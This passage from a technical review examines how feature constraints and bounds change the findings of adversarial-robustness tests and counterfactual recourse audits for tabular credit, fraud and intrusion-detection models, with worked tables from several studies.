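100 − (targeted success rate + rate of changed predictions + relative loss of accuracy)/3.

Only the first two of the three rates are discounted, and the worst-case score uses the most effective attack for each rate. The tool rated the intrusion detector "robust" under the original attacks (a score of 73) and "not robust" under attacks suited to tabular data (a score of 13). Silva and colleagues use this gap to warn that unsuitable attacks can lead a user to misjudge a model.

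The published rates make it possible to recalculate the score under other choices:

| Attacks | Discount | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|
| Original versions, as published | Yes | 73 |
| Original versions | No | 12 |
| Constrained versions and A2PM, as published | Yes, but with no effect | 13 |
| Constrained versions without A2PM | Yes, but with no effect | 56 |

Without the discount, the original attacks give a score of 12, almost the same as the 13 for the suitable attacks. That 13 comes entirely from A2PM, which the researchers ran only in the constrained set. The fairest comparison uses the same attacks in both sets and no discount. In that comparison, the constraints raise the score from 12 to 56, so they make the model look safer. The change from 73 to 13 therefore reflects the discount and the choice of attacks more than the effect of constraints. The published warning is still useful,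 because A2PM shows that realistic attacks can fool this detector very often.

### Training against unrealistic attacks

Even if unconstrained attacks are a poor test of robustness, they might be useful for training, because they take less computation to generate and a model that resists impossible changes might also resist possible ones. Dyrmishi and others tested this on text classification, botnet detection and malware detection in *On the Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2023). Depending on the task, unrealistic examples protected a model as well as realistic ones did or helped only a little.

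The CAA experiments give similarly mixed results. Simonetto and colleagues trained models on examples from ordinary PGD, which ignores relational constraints, and then attacked them with CAA, which enforces them. On Lending Club data, robust accuracy changed as follows:

| Model | Ordinary training | Training with PGD examples |
|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 7.9% | 70.3% |
| RLN | 0.0% | 63.0% |
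| VIME | 2.4% | 10.4% |
| STG | 53.6% | 12.1% |
| TabNet | 0.4% | 0.0% |

TabTransformer and RLN became far more robust without losing accuracy on unattacked data. STG and TabNet got worse because training damaged the models. Even with no attack, STG recognised only 15.6% of bad loans after training, down from 66.4%, and TabNet recognised none. On the phishing data, all five models improved, by 20 to 81 percentage points. These experiments don't include models trained on feasible examples, so they can't show whether realistic training would have been better still.

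In *FraudBench*, adversarial training was the best defence for the neural network on all three constrained datasets. On Lending Club, with the constraints and the mask enforced, it raised PR-AUC under attack from 0.105 to 0.316, slightly above the undefended network's score without an attack. The gains were smaller on IEEE-CIS, from 0.412 to 0.453, and on Sparkov, from 0.501 to 0.577.

### Foundation models for tables

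A tabular foundation model learns from large numbers of synthetic tables. It can then make predictions for a new dataset from a set of labelled example rows, called its context, without further training. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* tests two of these models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, using TabularBench's constrained attacks and three of its datasets. The attacker can see the model and its context but can change only the row that the model is classifying.

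On Lending Club data, robust accuracy under CAA was 8.5% for TabPFNv2 and 10.2% for TabICL, compared with 52.6% for STG. In the earlier CAA experiments on the same data, it was 9.1% for XGBoost and 22.3% for a random forest. The new models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, are therefore about as vulnerable to CAA as the tree ensembles they might replace.

Foundation models also make it easier to attack other models. An attacker who can't see inside a bank's model can build a substitute, find records that fool it and submit those to the bank. The substitute normally has to be trained, but a foundation model can serve as one when given only some labelled rows. The paper found that these attacks were competitive with those from a conventional substitute, and sometimes stronger.

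The paper's most successful defence for these foundation models leaves their weights unchanged and gradually replaces rows in the context with attacked versions. In one Lending Club test, it raised robust accuracy from 9.9% to 41.2%, still well below the 81.5% that STG reached with adversarial training.

### Clipping as a defence

Since attacks often produce out-of-range values, a bank might try clipping every incoming record to its feature bounds before the model runs. *FraudBench* tested a version of this defence that moved any numeric value more than three standard deviations from the training mean back to that limit. It never improved the neural network's PR-AUC under attack:

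| Dataset | No defence | Clipping at three standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| CCFD | 0.598 | 0.572 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | 0.367 |
| Lending Club | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Sparkov | 0.501 | 0.326 |

This is unsurprising because the attack's budget let it move a value by only 0.1 standard deviations. Clipping therefore can't affect a value that starts within 2.9 standard deviations of the mean, which covers 99.6% of values in a normally distributed column. But clipping does alter genuine extremes, and an unusually large payment may be one of the best signs of fraud. That probably explains the large drop on Sparkov.

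With a larger budget, clipping would change more adversarial examples, but it still wouldn't be a good defence. Suppose the loan applicant with a debt of 20 claims an income of 900, and the lender clips it to an upper bound of 140. The clipped income is still false but now plausible, and her score of 7.0 − 2.0 − 1.0 = 4.0 gets her the loan. For a tree ensemble, clipping to the training minimum and maximum doesn't change the prediction. Sending out-of-range applications to a person for review is better, provided the bounds are wide enough that few honest applicants fall outside them.

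### The effect of ranges alone

None of these experiments isolates the effect of feature bounds. Sheatsley and colleagues enforced class ranges throughout. The constrained attacks in AURORA round numbers and restore categories, but only A2PM learns numeric ranges. Simonetto and colleagues removed groups of relational constraints and left the ranges in place. The limit on bytes per packet applies to the ratio of two columns rather than to a single feature.

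*FraudBench* provides some indirect evidence. On IEEE-CIS, the repair step restored valid categories but didn't clip negative amounts or counts to 0. Afterwards, 54.7% of the attacked records still broke a constraint. Besides valid categories, the benchmark describes only those lower bounds for this dataset, so negative values are the likely cause. The attack flipped about 198 predictions, of which 93.7 were feasible. Clipping at 0 during the attack would have made the other 104 or so records feasible, and some of them might still have fooled the model.

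A budget of 0.1 standard deviations can push many records out of range because counts and amounts are often exactly 0, and any reduction makes them negative. With a small budget, a lower bound of 0 may therefore matter a great deal while an upper bound affects hardly any records.

A direct test of how much measured robustness comes from the bounds would run the same attack on the same model with and without ranges. Both runs would use the same budget, set in the features' original units, and the same other constraints. The run with ranges would clip values at every step, and each search would continue until the results stopped improving. The test would count every flip that satisfies the other constraints, even if its values are out of range.

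## How constraints change the findings of counterfactual studies

The main result of a recourse audit is the share of refused applicants who could still obtain approval. This share depends on the model and on which changes are permitted. Kothari and colleagues measured it on three credit datasets by working out every record that each applicant could reach.

### Listing every record a person can reach

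If A(x) is the set of permitted changes for a person with record x, the person's reachable set is

R(x) = {x + a : a ∈ A(x)}.

The set includes x itself, because a person may always change nothing. To build the set, an integer program finds the smallest permitted change, adds the resulting record to the set, excludes that change, and repeats until no permitted changes remain. The number of records grows quickly with the number of columns, so the method first splits the columns into groups, with no rule linking columns in different groups, and lists the possibilities for each group separately.

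The auditor then runs the model on every record in the list. If the model approves any of them, the person has recourse. If the model rejects them all and the list is complete, the person has no recourse. If the model rejects them all but the program stopped before completing the list, the auditor can't tell whether the person has recourse.

In the paper's smallest example, a lender has data on 150 people and uses two yes/no columns, which record whether someone has applied before and whether they are 60 or older. Both can change only from no to yes, so a person with two noes can reach all four combinations, while someone with two yeses is limited to their current record. The most accurate model refuses exactly the 42 people with two yeses, so none of them can ever get a loan, including the 15 who would repay.

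A reachable set depends only on the rules, so an auditor can build it once and use it for any number of models. Sometimes the auditor can use it to show that an applicant has recourse without running the model. Suppose 1,000 people in a dataset repaid their loans, and 50 of them have records that the applicant could reach. A model that wrongly refuses 40 of the 1,000 must approve at least 10 of those 50, so the applicant has recourse.

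Kothari and colleagues audited three types of model on HELOC (5,842 records), Give Me Some Credit (120,268) and a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants. They used only inherent constraints and compared the true answers with DiCE's output. All figures are shares of the applicants the model rejected.

| Dataset and model | No recourse exists | DiCE proposes an impossible change | DiCE finds nothing | DiCE finds nothing, but recourse exists |
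|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC, logistic regression | 22.2% | 34.4% | 42.4% | 21.0% |
| HELOC, XGBoost | 22.3% | 42.1% | 42.7% | 21.1% |
| HELOC, random forest | 31.3% | 29.5% | 50.7% | 19.8% |
| German, logistic regression | 7.4% | 16.6% | 7.9% | 0.9% |
| German, XGBoost | 7.1% | 23.1% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| German, random forest | 28.6% | 24.0% | 32.0% | 3.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression | 15.6% | 34.6% | 20.3% | 4.7% |
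| Give Me Some Credit, XGBoost | 16.5% | 34.7% | 21.5% | 5.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit, random forest | 0.2% | 57.7% | 2.3% | 2.3% |

### Loopholes and blindspots

Kothari and colleagues use "loophole" for a proposed change that breaks a constraint, and "blindspot" for a failure to find a change for someone who has recourse. For the XGBoost model on HELOC, about 78 of every 100 refused applicants had recourse. DiCE gave about 15 of these a plan they could follow, gave 41 an impossible plan (a loophole) and found nothing for 21 (a blindspot).

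A lender who took DiCE's "none found" message as proof that none exist would have told 42.7% of the refused applicants that they had no options, and would have been wrong for half of them. Loopholes are harder to notice than blindspots because the search appears to have succeeded. About 27% of the applicants received a plan that altered five or more features, and few people could check such a plan by eye.

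The actionable-recourse library of Ustun and colleagues can prove that a linear model offers no recourse, but it accepts only rules about single columns. Adding the missing rules can only shrink the set of allowed changes, so its proofs still hold. On HELOC, the library proved that 14.1% of the applicants refused by logistic regression had no recourse. Another 8.1% had no recourse only because of rules linking columns, and the library gave all of them impossible plans. It also gave impossible plans to 33% who had recourse by another route. On the German data, it missed recourse for 1.3% of refused applicants. An exact search over a larger set of changes should never miss recourse, so the spacing of the library's grid may be the cause.

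### Recourse that exists only because rules are missing

Kothari and colleagues also reran both libraries on HELOC with fewer rules. Subtracting the impossible plans from all the plans gives the share of refused applicants who received one they could use. These are the results for logistic regression, under which 77.8% had recourse:

| Rules that the library enforces | actionable-recourse: any plan | actionable-recourse: usable plan | DiCE: any plan | DiCE: usable plan |
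|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data types and fixed features | 99.9% | 4.4% | 65.6% | 15.3% |
| The same, plus features that can change in only one direction | 85.9% | 44.8% | 57.0% | 22.2% |

With the shorter list of rules, almost everyone seems to have recourse, but hardly any of the plans are possible. According to the paper's main text, recourse appears feasible for about 99% of applicants when the method enforces both whole-number and one-direction rules, but the detailed results give 85.9% with the one-direction rules and 99.9% without them.

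The rules also change which library looks better. DiCE produces more usable plans when neither library has direction constraints, but actionable-recourse produces twice as many as DiCE when both have them.

Numeric ranges barely affect these results. Before training the models, Kothari and colleagues turned most numeric columns into yes/no questions, such as whether monthly income is at least $3,000, $5,000 or $10,000. Outliers can't widen the range of a yes/no column, but the thresholds now serve as the bounds. Somebody who earns $2,900 a month can reach the top category in this audit, but the result doesn't show that their income would have to more than triple.

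One of the published rules for the Give Me Some Credit dataset is doubtful. The column recording whether debt payments equal or exceed income can change only from no to yes, so nobody can gain approval by paying down debt. Some of the 15.6% reported to have no recourse under logistic regression may therefore be able to gain approval.

Kothari and colleagues suggest using such audits to choose between models of similar accuracy. On HELOC, they would prefer XGBoost to a random forest because XGBoost leaves fewer people without recourse. Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, later audited the same three types of model on the same datasets. For HELOC, *Feature Responsiveness Scores* reports the same figures as the earlier study for logistic regression and the random forest, but 53.1% without recourse for XGBoost instead of 22.3%, which would reverse the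 advice. Since two of the three figures match exactly, the constraints were probably the same and the XGBoost models were different. In the earlier study, XGBoost's AUC was within 0.002 of logistic regression's on every test set, so it may have learned something close to a linear model.

### Applicants whom the data leave out

A reachable set shows whether one particular person has recourse. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* compares this approach with an exact search over groups, such as everyone of a given age and sex. For a group, a blindspot is a false claim that everyone has recourse, and a loophole is a false claim that nobody does.

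The study examined 155 groups in HELOC under a logistic regression model. Checking the training records in each group suggested that everyone had recourse in 91.6% of the groups. The exact search confirmed this for only 54.2%, so the check was wrong about 37.4% of the groups. Checking 100 randomly generated records in each group instead reduced this error to 12.3%.

These figures depend on feature bounds, because the study defines the possible applicants as the smallest box that contains the available data. Widening the box would add possible applicants, some of whom might have no recourse, but it would also add records that existing applicants could move to. An analyst can't predict whether the figures would rise or fall without running the search again.

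The search needs no data if the analyst can describe the possible records. The paper applies it to a Pennsylvania sentencing tool that adds up points for 37 features and rates an offender as low-risk below 5 points. The analysis let every feature except age and gender change, including a person's entire criminal history, as long as the features stayed consistent with each other. It still found two groups, defined by age and gender, that could never be rated low-risk, one of which was men aged 21 to 25. This evidence is strong because the limits on changes were so loose.

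### What the credit audits found

Ustun and colleagues kept the constraints fixed and changed the model. In their first audit, they used data on 30,000 credit-card customers to train logistic regression models with increasingly strong L1 penalties, which push the weights of less useful features to zero. The test error hardly changed. Everyone the model refused had recourse under weak penalties, but some people lost it under strong ones because the model had dropped features they could change. Among those who still had recourse, the median of the largest percentile shift required in any feature rose from 0.20 to 0.39.

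Repeating the audit with different features locked revealed that the loss of recourse came from a column recording whether a person had ever defaulted. Replacing it with a column for recent defaults would let people regain recourse over time.

In their second audit, described earlier, leaving people under 35 out of the training data raised the median cost for young adults from 0.14 to 0.66. Costs for other age groups differed less. A 28-year-old in their example had four ways to gain approval under the model trained on all ages and one under the model trained without people under 35.

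The limits on feature changes were loose enough that this harm appeared as a difference in how far applicants had to change their features. If the auditor had let each feature move by at most 50 percentiles, at least half of the refused young adults would have had no recourse under the model trained without them, while most of those with recourse under the full model would have kept it. An auditor who used this tighter limit and reported only whether recourse existed would have described the same harm as exclusion from credit.

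### When only one method knows the rules

*PACE* (Iakovets, Samarathunga and colleagues, 2026) presents a search method that generates only records that obey a written set of rules. The paper tests it on a neural network that predicts income from five columns of the Adult census data. The rules fix age and sex. Education can move one level, occupation can change only by moves on a permitted list, and weekly hours can change by 5 or 10.

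PACE found a counterfactual for 24.0% of 1,000 people, and all of its counterfactuals satisfied the rules. DiCE found one for 74.2% of them, but only 4.2% of its counterfactuals satisfied the rules. A random search without the rules found one for 77.8%, and 2.7% of its counterfactuals satisfied them.

The perfect score is a consequence of the test's design, as Iakovets and colleagues acknowledge. They define plausibility as obeying the rules, and PACE can't produce anything else. Its low success rate also follows largely from the rules. To separate the rules from the search, they gave both PACE and a random search the same permitted set for 200 people:

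| Method | Found a counterfactual | Average features changed | Obeys the rules | Seconds per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search that ignores the rules, then discards violations | 22.0% | 1.09 | 100% | 0.067 |
| Random search within the rules | 29.5% | 1.31 | 100% | 0.066 |
| PACE | 29.5% | 1.31 | 100% | 0.097 |

Random search did exactly as well as PACE, and was faster, when both used the same constraints. If a study gives the constraints to only one method, its plausibility scores are therefore weak evidence of which method searches better. A fair comparison applies the same constraints to every method. If a method can't accept a constraint, the tester can discard the counterfactuals that violate it and count them as failures, although this still penalises the method for searching where the constraint doesn't allow.

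Distance from real records is a more informative measure because it doesn't refer to the rules. Iakovets and colleagues computed the average distance from each counterfactual to its five nearest training records. It was 0.354 for PACE and 0.944 for the unconstrained search, so the rules did lead to records more like real ones. But this comparison also applies the rules to only one method, and a random search within the rules might have matched PACE here too. The two averages may also cover different people. If each average includes only the people for whom the method succeeded, PACE's covers a smaller group whose predictions were easier to flip. Comparing only people for whom both methods succeeded would remove this problem.

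A record can also obey the rules and still be impossible. PACE's rules let education move down as well as up, so a person with a doctorate can lose it. They also let a person gain a degree without growing older. Both kinds of record count as fully plausible in this test.

### Widening the limits and nothing else

The same paper contains one of the few experiments that change only the size of the permitted set. Iakovets and colleagues extended the permitted moves from one step to six while keeping the network and the fixed features the same. They checked every permitted record, so a failure meant that no permitted counterfactual existed.

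| Permitted steps | Average number of permitted records | Counterfactual exists | Random search with 80 tries finds one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| 2 | 185 | 41.3% | 38.4% |
| 3 | 330 | 49.3% | 45.4% |
| 4 | 503 | 60.7% | 54.5% |
| 5 | 703 | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| 6 | 925 | 82.7% | 76.0% |

Wider limits raised the success rate by 59 percentage points, while the choice of search method never changed it by more than 10. The experiment varied limits on change rather than each column's minimum and maximum, but it shows how strongly the permitted set can determine a study's main result.

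PACE has one ordinary feature bound, which keeps weekly hours between 1 and 80. The Adult dataset includes people who work up to 99 hours. PACE lets somebody who works 95 hours reduce them by at most 10, to 85, which is still above the bound. The published program then clips the value to 80, a larger change than the rules allow. An earlier version discarded such values, which would have left this person with no permitted record. The bound determines the result for people who work such long hours, but there are few of them, so the effect on the averages is probably small.

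Other studies show that constraints can have side effects. When Furman and colleagues applied their strictest rules to the Adult data, the average outlier score of the counterfactuals rose from 0.22 to 0.25, so the permitted records were slightly less typical of the data. Retraining the generator with those rules raised the share of successful counterfactuals from 97% to 99%, but increased their average numeric distance from 0.28 to 0.33. Bobek and colleagues tested their method with and without the term that rewards plausible combinations. With the term, plausibility was about 20% higher, but the counterfactuals were less varied and changed more features, and the model's probability for the desired prediction was 10% lower.

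Both of these studies kept the prediction model fixed, whereas *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) changes the model. Its training procedure generates counterfactuals within each feature's range and penalises the model if they don't resemble real records from the desired class. It also discourages the model from relying on features that people can't change. With those features held constant, the changes needed to reach a valid counterfactual were on average 19% smaller than for conventionally trained models.

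### Which features seem important

Constraints also affect which features an explanation mentions. In the United States, lenders must give refused applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Many lenders choose these reasons with SHAP or LIME, which score how much each feature contributed to a prediction without accounting for whether the applicant can change it.

Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues propose a responsiveness score instead. A feature's score is the share of permitted changes to that feature alone that would lead to approval. In their example, a 24-year-old has three loans and no guarantor. She could reduce her loans to two, one or none. The model would approve her with two or none, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor would always lead to approval, so that feature scores 1. Age scores 0 because she can't change it.

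Of the HELOC applicants whom logistic regression refused, 41.0% could gain approval by changing one feature, 36.8% had to change several and 22.2% had no recourse. A list of single features could therefore help at most 41.0% of them. According to *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, lists of four features chosen by SHAP included one that could gain approval on its own for 22.7% of refused applicants, and lists chosen by LIME did so for 7.3%. Removing immutable features from the SHAP lists raised the figure only to 29.7%, because changing a mutable feature may not change the decision.

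Responsiveness scores depend on feature bounds too. Take the loan applicant who earns 30 and owes 20, in thousands of dollars. She needs an income of 60 or a debt of 5. Suppose that her income can only rise and her debt can only fall, with every permitted value equally likely:

| Upper bound on income | Score for income | Score for debt |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| 66 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
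| 50 | 0 | 0.25 |

For the same formula and applicant, income is more responsive than debt if the bound is above 70 and less responsive if it is below 70. Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues suggest loose bounds for features without a natural limit, such as 0 to a billion for income. The applicant's income would then score more than 0.999, even though she may be unable to double it. Their main experiments largely avoid this problem because they use yes/no versions of the numeric columns.

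A score computed under loose constraints is not generally an upper limit on the true responsiveness, although the paper describes it as one. If the applicant's debt could take any value from 0 to 60, only 5/60 of the changes would work, giving a score of 0.08. Ruling out increases in debt raises the score to 0.25. Only a score of exactly 0 is certain to stay the same under tighter constraints.

Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Responsiveness Verification*, extend the idea to changes in several features and estimate the score by random sampling, which also works for continuous columns. If n sampled changes all fail, an auditor can conclude that fewer than a share τ of the permitted changes succeed, with an error probability of at most α, provided that

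n > ln α / ln(1 − τ).

For τ = 0.01 and α = 0.01, this takes 459 samples. But some changes may still work even if fewer than 1% do. If an outlier extends the range of debt to 600, only 5/600 of the values, or 0.8%, lead to approval. The applicant would fall below the 1% threshold although she could still get the loan by repaying 15. The same framework lets an auditor remove one constraint at a time and measure the effect on responsiveness. For feature bounds, it would be safer to record both the share of changes that succeed and whether any do.

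### Gaps between groups

In their third audit, Ustun and colleagues trained a model on the German loan data without the gender column, then compared men and women with the same true outcome and similar predicted risk. The difficulty of recourse still differed between the men and women because their other features had different values, so different changes were available to them.

The size of such a gap depends on which feature changes the auditor allows. Suppose one applicant earns 30 and owes 10, and another earns 10 and owes nothing. Both score −0.5 in the loan model. The table gives the smallest total change in income and debt that would get each applicant the loan.

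| Permitted changes | Applicant with debt | Applicant without debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income up to 200, debt down to 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Income up to 200, debt can't fall | 10 | 10 |
| Income rises by at most 5, debt down to 0 | 5 | None |

If the two applicants represented two groups, an auditor could report a gap, no gap or the exclusion of one group, all from the same model.

*Fair Recourse for All* (Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues, 2026) sets out several fairness goals for counterfactuals, including that different groups should be equally able to obtain recourse and that they should have a similar number of options. Whether either goal is met depends on which options the permitted set includes. The paper treats a counterfactual as plausible if its values lie within the ranges observed in the dataset and it isn't an outlier. A shared range can still restrict one group more than another, as the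 limit on income does in the example.

They also want similar people to receive similar counterfactuals, which hard limits can prevent. Suppose income can't exceed 36 and debt can't change. An applicant who owes 8.0 can reach a score of 0 and get the loan, but someone with the same income who owes 8.1 can reach only −0.01 and has no recourse. An auditor can find such cases by moving each limit slightly and counting how many people in each group gain or lose recourse. A gap between groups is better evidence of unfairness in the model if it persists across all the limits that the parties consider reasonable.
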